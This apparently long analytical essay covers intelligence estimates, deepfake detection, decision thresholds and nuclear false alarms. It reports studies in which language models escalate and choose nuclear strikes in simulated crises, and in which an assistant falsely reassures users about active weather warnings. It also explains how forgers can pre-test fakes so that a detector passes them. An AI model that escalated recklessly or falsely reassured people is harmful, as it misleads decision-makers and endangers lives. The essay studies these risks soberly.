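*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai and colleagues, gives a convincing reason for the overconfidence. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model scores best by always guessing. The paper proposes telling the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 90 per cent sure, and deducting nine points for a mistake. At a confidence of *p*, the expected score for answering is *p* − 9(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is above 0.9. An agency could grade its own tools this way.

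*What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that people overestimated how often models were right when they read the models' ordinary explanations. Longer explanations raised readers' confidence but were no more accurate. This overestimation decreased when the researchers adjusted the wording to match the model's internal confidence, measured by the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. A tool should therefore not let the model choose freely between "likely" and "almost certainly". Software can instead choose the term using a confidence score that the agency has tested.

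Models have recently done best at forecasting. The platform Metaculus compared teams of ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. A year earlier they had led by about 20 points. Metaculus bases its points on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A 20-point lead is roughly the difference between giving that outcome 57 per cent and giving it 70 per cent, and a 0.26-point lead is roughly the difference between 70 and 70.2 per cent.

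This large improvement is good evidence that AI systems can give useful probabilities about world events. But the score depends on knowledge as well as calibration, so it does not establish how well calibrated any one bot was. The result also comes from a team of bots, whose errors can partly cancel out, while an analyst may be using only one assistant.

A more basic reason not to extend the result to doubtful images is that a forger can check that a model will get a picture wrong before releasing it, whereas nobody does this with forecasting questions. Suppose a model passes 90 per cent of genuine images and 10 per cent of fakes. On an even mixture, an image that it passes has a 90 per cent chance of being genuine, so a model that reports "90 per cent" is perfectly calibrated. Suppose forgers then try each fake on the same model and release only those it passes. The model will pass every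 fake it receives. If the mixture is still even, an image it passes has only a 0.9 / (0.9 + 1) chance of being genuine, or 47 per cent, but the model would still report 90 per cent.

Forecasters get regular feedback because every question eventually gets an answer. An agency gets no such feedback on a forgery it fails to detect, and if it counts the forgery as genuine, the model's record will look more accurate than it is.

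### The "machine-generated" label

In 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the US imagery agency NGA, described a new label for intelligence products that no person had worked on. The label frames each product with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reports that software also automatically fills in a matrix on the label, showing whether a machine interpreted the image, distributed the product, or both. Whitworth wanted commanders, the defence secretary and the president to have this information so they could "possibly ask additional questions".

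The label is accurate and useful, but it describes how NGA made the product, not whether the evidence was authentic. If a person rather than a machine counts the vehicles in a fabricated picture, the product will have no label, and a busy reader may find that reassuring. Whitworth's description suggests a simple extension to the matrix, which could have another row for the evidence, recording where the image came from and whether anyone had checked its file, place and date.

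### What analysts want, and whether explanations help

Matthew Wright, a computer scientist at the Rochester Institute of Technology, and colleagues worked with 30 US intelligence analysts, 24 American journalists and 11 Bangladeshi journalists to study what they need from deepfake detection tools. They concluded that these users need effective, reliable and explainable tools that handle video, audio and images in one place, according to *Towards an All-in-One Media Forensics Tool* (2026), the University of Zurich's announcement of a talk by Wright. They propose organising the interface around an ontology, a formal map of concepts and how they relate.

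*Designing Deepfake Detection Systems* (Bezzaoui, Jarvers and colleagues, 2025) reports that practitioners interviewed in journalism, security and finance were also concerned about "black-box" tools that give no reasons. Showing all the results in one window would save time in a crisis, but merging them into one score would hide whether the fault is in the file, the soundtrack or the caption, and whether two agreeing detectors share a weakness.

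The features users ask for do not necessarily make them more accurate. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues had people answer questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong, and did not improve their results over showing only the answer and the AI's confidence. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments and found that adding explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

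Neither paper tested analysts judging suspicious images. The closest evidence comes from *Dungeons & Deepfakes* (2024), in which 24 US journalists role-played covering breaking news with a deepfake detector. They checked diligently but sometimes relied too heavily on the detector's results. The study was about unreliable tools, so it doesn't show whether explanations would have helped.

Teaching analysts what to look for has better support. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) tested 32 US government analysts before and after a 30-minute lesson. Each analyst judged 40 images before the lesson and 40 different ones after it. Half the analysts saw the two sets in the opposite order, so the researchers could compare trained and untrained analysts on the same images.

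In one study, a lesson raised analysts' accuracy at telling real images from AI-generated ones from 72 to 81 per cent, mostly because they wrongly rejected fewer real photographs. By the study's estimates, untrained analysts called 78 per cent of the synthetic images AI-generated, but also about 33 per cent of the real ones, so their verdict of "AI-generated" had a likelihood ratio of 2.4. The lesson cut those false alarms by 14 percentage points and increased the share of synthetic images detected by 4 points, though the increase was not statistically significant. Together, these changes raised the ratio to a little over 4. Even a trained analyst's verdict of "AI-generated" is therefore fairly weak evidence when fakes are rare.

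The result is still encouraging, because training in earlier studies had tended to make people more suspicious of real images. The difference may be due to the lesson's seven real photographs with flaws such as compression marks, included to teach analysts that a flaw does not prove AI was involved. But the estimate for real images is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from less than 1 point to almost 28. The researchers tested everyone within the same 90-minute session and only on pictures of people. The flaws they taught may also disappear as generators improve.

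The analysts also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. An agency that recorded such ratings alongside the correct answers, once they were known, could learn whether its most confident analysts are right most often.

A tool's explanation would be useful if, like the lesson, it pointed to a detail the analyst could check in seconds, such as the identically parked cars in the *Tehran Times* pictures.

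### A report on the border shelling

The earlier comparison of hypotheses about the border post gave a 48 per cent chance that the accused neighbour attacked and a 37 per cent chance that the accuser staged it. The second figure depends heavily on the assumption that 3 per cent of such incidents are staged. It falls to 16 per cent if only 1 per cent are staged, and rises to 55 per cent if 6 per cent are. The report should include this range because it is the clearest reason for low confidence.

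The wording on the video can follow the practice of Siwei Lyu's forensics laboratory. Its members never declare an item real or fake, according to the University at Buffalo (2023), and state only whether they have found evidence of generative AI. Following ICD 203, likelihood and confidence go in separate sentences:

> Explosions very likely hit the border post at dawn (91 per cent), but the evidence does not establish who was responsible. There is a roughly even chance that the neighbour attacked (48 per cent). It is unlikely, but still more than one chance in three, that the accusing government staged the attack (37 per cent). It is very unlikely that a third party attacked (6 per cent) or that there was no attack (9 per cent). Confidence in this assessment is low because the video and the television report both come from the accusing government, and the estimate for staging could reasonably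 be anywhere from 16 to 55 per cent. The estimates depend most on the casualty count that state television gave nine minutes after the stated time of the attack. Without it, the estimate for the neighbour rises to about 80 per cent and the estimate for staging falls to 8. A detector flagged the video as possibly synthetic, but it also flags one genuine video in five, and nobody has examined the original file. Proof that a television crew was already at the post for an innocent reason would remove most of the case for staging, while a television report prepared before dawn would greatly strengthen it. Measurements of the craters could show where any shells came from.

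An AI tool can fill in most of this form, but the percentages should come from a recorded calculation that an analyst can open and change. If a language model writes them without such a calculation, a figure like "37 per cent" may have no basis beyond sounding plausible.

### Do leaders read any of this?

Working analysts have good reason to doubt the ICD 203 scale. One analyst, who has written and edited thousands of assessments, says in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage used the ICD 203 framework. The writer calls the scale "restrictive and cumbersome" and argues that the best intelligence is often an email or a phone call to the customer. But the same article shows why a scale is useful. The writer defines "quite unlikely" as less than 30 per cent of the time, but that phrase is not on the scale, and another reader could easily take it to mean 10 per cent.

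A second article in The Cipher Brief criticizes the directive for placing relevance to the decision-maker fifth among its nine tradecraft standards, on the sixth of eight pages. That is a fair point about the document, but a probability can be both precise and relevant.

Numerical estimates can also fail to help the person making the decision. Before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, advisers gave President Barack Obama estimates ranging from about 40 to 95 per cent that bin Laden was in the compound. Obama later complained that the probabilities had disguised uncertainty instead of giving him more useful information. But the advisers were mostly weighing the same evidence differently, and somebody could have worked out why before the meeting. Without that explanation, a president has to work out why the estimates differ, which is the analysts' job.

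The full report on the border post is mainly for the staff who question the analyst and for whoever scores the judgment later. The minister needs a version short enough for a phone call:

> We do not know who fired. It may well have been the neighbour, but there is more than one chance in three that the accusing government staged it. We are checking when its television report was made, and the answer could change our view.

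## Warning and decision under time pressure

The minister still has to decide what to do, perhaps within minutes. The decision depends on the probabilities and on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A warning threshold is the probability above which acting is better than holding back.

### Deriving the threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the neighbour attacked, *W* the loss from acting if it did not, and *F* the loss from failing to act if it did. Let the loss from a correct decision be zero.

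- If the minister acts, the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*W*, because acting is a mistake only if the neighbour did not attack.
- If the minister holds back, the expected cost is *pF*.

Acting is better when *pF* is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*, which rearranges to:

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *F*)

Suppose the minister is thinking of putting border troops on alert. A needless alert uses some fuel and deprives the troops of some sleep, so call that harm 1. Leaving them unprepared for a real attack is much worse, so call that harm 9. The threshold for ordering the alert is then a probability of attack of 1 / (1 + 9), or 10 per cent.

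An air strike on the neighbour's barracks is different because a mistaken strike kills people and may start a war. Wrongly holding back does much less harm, as long as the government can still strike tomorrow. If we rate these harms at 99 and 1, the threshold for striking is 99 / (99 + 1), or 99 per cent.

In the border case, the probability that the neighbour attacked was 48 per cent, so the minister should alert the troops but not order the strike. The uncertainty about staging doesn't affect either decision. If the chance of staging is anywhere from 16 to 55 per cent, the chance that the neighbour attacked is between about 34 and 64 per cent, still well above 10 per cent and well below 99.

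The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms, which people will disagree about. Even an alert can do serious harm if the neighbour sees troops moving and prepares for war in response. If that risk raises the harm of a needless alert from 1 to 9, the threshold rises to 50 per cent.

### What one more check is worth

The minister can also wait for more evidence. Suppose analysts find an innocent explanation for the early television report, which raises the probability that the neighbour attacked to 80 per cent, and that the losses are less lopsided than before, at 70 for a mistaken strike and 30 for wrongly holding back. Striking now would be better than never striking, because the probability is above the threshold of 70 per cent. The expected loss from striking now would be 0.2 × 70 = 14.

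Inspectors could first measure the craters. They have a 90 per cent chance of finding that the shells came from the neighbour's side of the border if the neighbour fired, and a 10 per cent chance if it did not.

- If the craters point to the neighbour, the probability rises to 97 per cent and the minister strikes. The expected cost from mistaken strikes is 0.2 × 0.1 × 70 = 1.4.
- If they do not, it falls to 31 per cent and the minister holds back. The expected cost from missed attacks is 0.8 × 0.1 × 30 = 2.4.

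The check lowers the total from 14 to 3.8, so waiting for it is better unless the delay is expected to add more than 10.2 to the total.

A check is useful for a decision only if its result could change that decision. With the earlier costs of 99 and 1, even the most incriminating crater measurement would leave the probability at 97 per cent, below the 99 per cent threshold, so it could not justify the strike by itself, though it would still be useful for other purposes.

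### Test data taken for an attack, 1979

Shortly before 9 a.m. on 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), the joint American and Canadian warning centre in Colorado, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, so did screens at the Pentagon's command centre and its backup site. NORAD's system sent its warnings to other command centres automatically, so all three sites were showing the same warning. A simulated attack had accidentally entered the live system during what the National Security Archive describes as routine testing of an overworked computer.

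Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the checks to President Jimmy Carter in a memorandum included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). Some warning information went directly from the sensors to the Pentagon and to Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. Within sixty seconds, officers at both places noticed that some of the information did not fit a real attack. The warning satellites were working normally but showed no launches. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars, also working, detected none.

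Brown wrote that officers judged the attack false in less than six minutes. A missile from a Soviet silo takes about half an hour to reach the United States, so the officers would have had more than twenty minutes left. A missile from a submarine near the coast could have arrived in perhaps ten minutes, which would have left very little time to consult the president.

Accounts differ on some points. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says the assessment took eight minutes. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) says that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes, but Brown wrote that nobody had ordered a higher alert for the nuclear forces. Brown had good reason to reassure the president, so his account isn't conclusive. He acknowledged that fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft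 had taken off. All the steps described in these accounts were reversible.

The warning system had other failures. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by the US Congress's audit office, lists five occasions between October 1979 and June 1980 when senior officers held a conference to assess a possible threat. A radar misidentified a falling rocket body as a missile launch, and a faulty computer part twice produced false signs of an attack. In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four missiles from submarines for training, and one seemed to be heading for the United States. That incident resembles a miscaptioned photograph, because the missiles were real but misinterpreted. NORAD later built a separate site for testing software. GAO warned that mistakes like the one in March could happen again, since no system can cover every exception.

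### Stanislav Petrov's decision, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet command centre outside Moscow when the satellite warning system reported five American missiles. The Irregular Warfare Center, part of the US Defense Department, says the alert was at the system's highest confidence level and the rules required Petrov to report it up the chain of command immediately. He instead told army headquarters that the system had malfunctioned. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds.

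Petrov had little independent evidence. Ground radars cannot detect a missile until it comes over the horizon, so they could not confirm or rule out an attack until well into the missile's half-hour flight. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) gives two reasons for his doubt: the United States seemed unlikely to attack with only five missiles, and the satellite system was new and relatively untested.

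These were good reasons. A fault could easily produce five false launches, whereas a planned first strike would probably involve hundreds of missiles. The Irregular Warfare Center probably overstates the risk by calling a retaliatory strike "almost certain" if Petrov had reported an attack. His superiors could also have doubted the warning or waited for the radars.

### The surprise of October 1973

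Petrov relied partly on an assumption about how the enemy would behave. Ten years earlier, Israeli military intelligence had relied on the same kind of assumption and been wrong.

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel at about 2 p.m. on 6 October 1973. Israeli intelligence had seen many of the preparations. Egyptian troops and bridging equipment had gathered at the Suez Canal, Syria had moved forces forward, and Soviet families had hurriedly left both countries. But its analysts believed Egypt would not fight until it had weapons that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. They explained the Egyptian movements as an exercise and the Syrian ones as fear of an Israeli attack.

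Troop movements were weak evidence, since an exercise can look much like preparation for war. The departure of the Soviet families was stronger evidence, because an exercise gives no reason to evacuate families. The analysts still rated war as "low probability". They gave no number, so ministers could not compare the estimate with a threshold for calling up reserves. If the costs of calling up reserves were similar to those of the border alert, even a 10 per cent chance of war would have justified calling them up.

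A well-placed Egyptian source warned Israel the night before the attack. With only hours left, Prime Minister Golda Meir approved a large call-up of reserves but rejected a pre-emptive air strike, partly to keep American support. It was sensible to set a lower threshold for calling up reserves than for striking first, but the call-up came too late for most reservists to reach the front before the attack.

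### Does guarding against one error invite the other?

The political scientist Richard Betts argued in 1978 that intelligence failures are inevitable, partly because guarding against one kind of error leads to another. After a surprise attack, analysts warn more readily and so raise more false alarms. Leaders then stop listening, which makes another surprise more likely. In spring 1973, for example, Israel took costly precautions against an Egyptian attack that did not come. Its intelligence chiefs had doubted the danger, so the false alarm made their doubts more persuasive in October, when Egypt did attack.

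An AI tool can also give false reassurance or raise false alarms. Fadurudeen (2026), in *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, tested an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude on 117 cases built from real US weather alerts. When the assistant had a neutral prompt and could not see the alerts, it gave false reassurance in 26 of the 69 cases in which a warning was active. Telling it to disclose that it could not see the alerts did not help. Access to the alerts eliminated the false reassurance, but with the neutral prompt the assistant then raised some alarm in 87.5 per cent of cases with no alert. With the alerts and a more carefully designed prompt, it made neither error.

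Betts's argument holds when the evidence stays the same, because moving the threshold then only trades one kind of error for the other. Better evidence can reduce both, as direct sensor data did in 1979. Setting separate thresholds for separate actions also helps, since a government can raise its alert level fairly often without ever firing. Betts's worry still applies to the alerts, because troops who have repeatedly been put on alert for nothing may respond slowly to the next one.

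### Do people trust machines too much?

Automation bias is over-reliance on a machine's advice, and algorithm aversion is unjustified rejection of it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023; final version 2024) studied both in a national security setting. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, a larger sample than in most earlier experiments, to decide within seconds whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants then received randomly right or wrong advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst, and could change their answers.

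People who knew little about AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. This rose to 25 per cent among people with moderate knowledge of AI and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Some knowledge of AI therefore seems to increase reliance on it. But these figures include changes after both good and bad advice, so they measure reliance rather than error.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. The cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of the easier trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. In trials with wrong AI advice alone, and after adjusting for differences such as skill at the task, the estimates were 8.3 per cent for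 the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

The paper reports algorithm aversion in about 45 per cent of trials for both groups, but this figure is probably inflated. The number of trials is close to what it would be if the researchers had counted every easier round with AI advice. If so, the 45 per cent includes trials in which people already had the right answer and saw no reason to change it.

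The cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answers when the adviser had supposedly been extensively tested as when testing was still under way. The public hardly distinguished between the two. This suggests that a tool's performance record can help trained users. But the study doesn't establish that training caused the difference between the cadets and the public, and Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

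Tao's undergraduate thesis, *AI-nuclear integration*, came closer to Petrov's situation. In it, 113 people judged five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea, with less than two minutes for each. In the last crisis, the visible evidence looked fairly calm, but a supposed AI adviser put the chance of a North Korean nuclear launch at 67 per cent and recommended striking first.

| Participants' experience of the AI adviser | Launched a nuclear strike |
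|---|---|
| No AI adviser | 8.8% |
| Adviser had been reliable so far | 31.4% |
| Adviser had made an obvious mistake earlier | 9.1% |

The groups were small, so the 31.4 per cent probably represents only about 11 people. No participants received the same advice from a human, so some may have been deferring to advice in general rather than to AI. People clearly became more sceptical after seeing the adviser fail, but the last warning was always false, so the experiment can't show whether they would also have ignored a true one, which is what Betts would worry about.

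Participants tended to launch once they put the chance of an enemy launch above roughly 61 per cent. Under the threshold formula, they were treating a mistaken nuclear strike as only about 1.6 times as bad as wrongly holding back (0.61 / 0.39). Real leaders would presumably take a mistaken strike more seriously than people answering a survey.

### Language models in simulated crises

Language models might draft the options a leader sees, so researchers have tested how these models behave in crises. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reviews the early results. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that all five models they tested tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly. In 2025, Xu and colleagues found much the same in 12 newer models.

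Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. No model ever made a concession, even when it was losing. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold for using tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain some of the difference. Still, an agency that tests a model only without a deadline could badly misjudge how it would behave in a real crisis.

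*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to recommend actions in 151 scenarios, repeating each question five times. Models gave the same answer all five times on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. Models chose nuclear options 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States, though some of this gap may reflect real differences in policy.

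The models had to choose from a fixed list that did not include requesting more information, so the results cannot show whether a model would identify when one more check was worth the delay.

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports more optimistic results. Reducing the randomness of one small model's answers cut its average escalation score by 48 per cent, and telling it to think about de-escalation first cut the score by 57 per cent. Both controls are useful and easy to apply. But the score measures how aggressive an answer is, not whether it is right, so a model that always recommended restraint would score well even during a real attack.

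None of these three recent studies tested fabricated evidence. Payne's comes closest, because the models could send deceptive signals and random accidents sometimes made a move more aggressive than the model had chosen. The opponent could mistake an accident for a deliberate attack, but the move had still happened. A direct test would give a model the same crisis with a genuine video, a forged one or none, and let it request checks on the evidence. Researchers would also need to run it on current models, since the ones in these studies are at least a generation old.

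### Deepfakes and nuclear warning

A forged video can change what officials expect before a false alarm arrives, even though it cannot fool a satellite that detects the heat of rocket motors. Suppose an alarm is 1,000 times as likely during an attack as at any other time. If the chance of an attack that day is one in a million, an alarm raises that chance to about 0.1 per cent. If a forged speech has persuaded officials that the chance is one in a thousand, the same alarm raises their estimate to about 50 per cent.

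ThinkTankWeekly's *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (2025) summarises a *Foreign Affairs* essay arguing that deepfakes could create false signals of a country's intentions. In June 2023 hackers broadcast such a forgery in Russian regions near Ukraine, a fake address in which Vladimir Putin announced martial law and mobilisation. Officials denied it quickly, and Ukraine had no nuclear weapons to put on alert.

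A forgery does not have to be sophisticated to provoke an official response. In December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, responded to a made-up news story about an Israeli nuclear threat by publicly reminding Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry replied that the threat was fictitious.

Other recent work on AI and nuclear risk focuses on dangers besides deepfakes. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, lists machine miscalculation and the speed of AI-enabled warfare, among others. The European Leadership Network's *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (2026) covers human biases and the new ones that AI advice may introduce. *Devil on the Shoulder* (2026), a conference abstract, argues that AI advice may push leaders towards aggression. The case for worrying about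 deepfakes still rests mostly on reasoning and a few incidents, not experiments.

### Should an unverified image ever decide the matter?

One possible rule is that an unverified image should neither trigger nor block an irreversible act. The argument for it is:

1. A government should take an irreversible act only if the probability that it is justified exceeds a high threshold.
2. Someone who wants to provoke or prevent the act can supply a false image for that purpose.
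3. Until somebody verifies an image, officials cannot tell whether it is one of these.
4. Officials should not let an image change an irreversible decision if they cannot tell whether someone supplied it to deceive them.
5. Therefore an unverified image should neither trigger nor block an irreversible act.

The fourth premise is the doubtful one. An unverified image may still be some evidence, because most images are not planted. If the probability based on other evidence is 97 per cent, an image with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises it to just over 99 per cent, enough to cross the threshold for the air strike. Following the rule means ignoring this evidence. That loss is usually worth accepting, because a deceiver has the strongest reason to supply the last piece of evidence when they know that a government is close to striking.

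The part about blocking is harder to defend. Suppose a government is 99.5 per cent sure that a building is a missile depot, and someone posts a picture of children in its yard. If the picture is four times as likely to appear when the building is a school as when it is a depot, the probability that it is a depot falls to 98 per cent, below the threshold. Ignoring the picture could be a terrible mistake. But if any such picture could stop a strike for good, armies would post them to protect their depots, much as guilty parties use the liar's dividend to dismiss real evidence. The rule should therefore let an unverified image delay an irreversible act while someone checks the image, but not cancel the act.

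Delay can be dangerous. If a video appears to show missiles leaving for a city, officials should sound the sirens and ready the air defences before anyone verifies the video. The rule allows this because these steps are reversible and require little evidence.

In July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, because its crew took the plane for an attacking fighter. If losing the ship would have been about as bad as destroying an airliner, the threshold for firing was around a 50 per cent chance that the plane was hostile. The crew had only minutes to decide, too little time for a full investigation. But according to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, and the crew rejected this under extreme stress. With so little time, the only verification possible is to consult another sensor,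 which would have been enough in this case.

An unverified image alone would rarely justify firing on an aircraft, even if the threshold were a 50 per cent probability that the aircraft is hostile. If 2 per cent of approaching aircraft are hostile, an image with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises that probability to only about 7.5 per cent.

The rule is hardest to follow when a country's nuclear forces might not survive a first strike. Waiting could then leave it unable to respond, so the harm assigned to wrongly holding back might rise from 1 to 99, and the threshold for launching would fall from 99 to 50 per cent. A government can do most about this before a crisis, for example by keeping some missiles on submarines that an enemy cannot easily find. Its leaders can then wait for the radars, because they could still respond if the attack turned out to be real.
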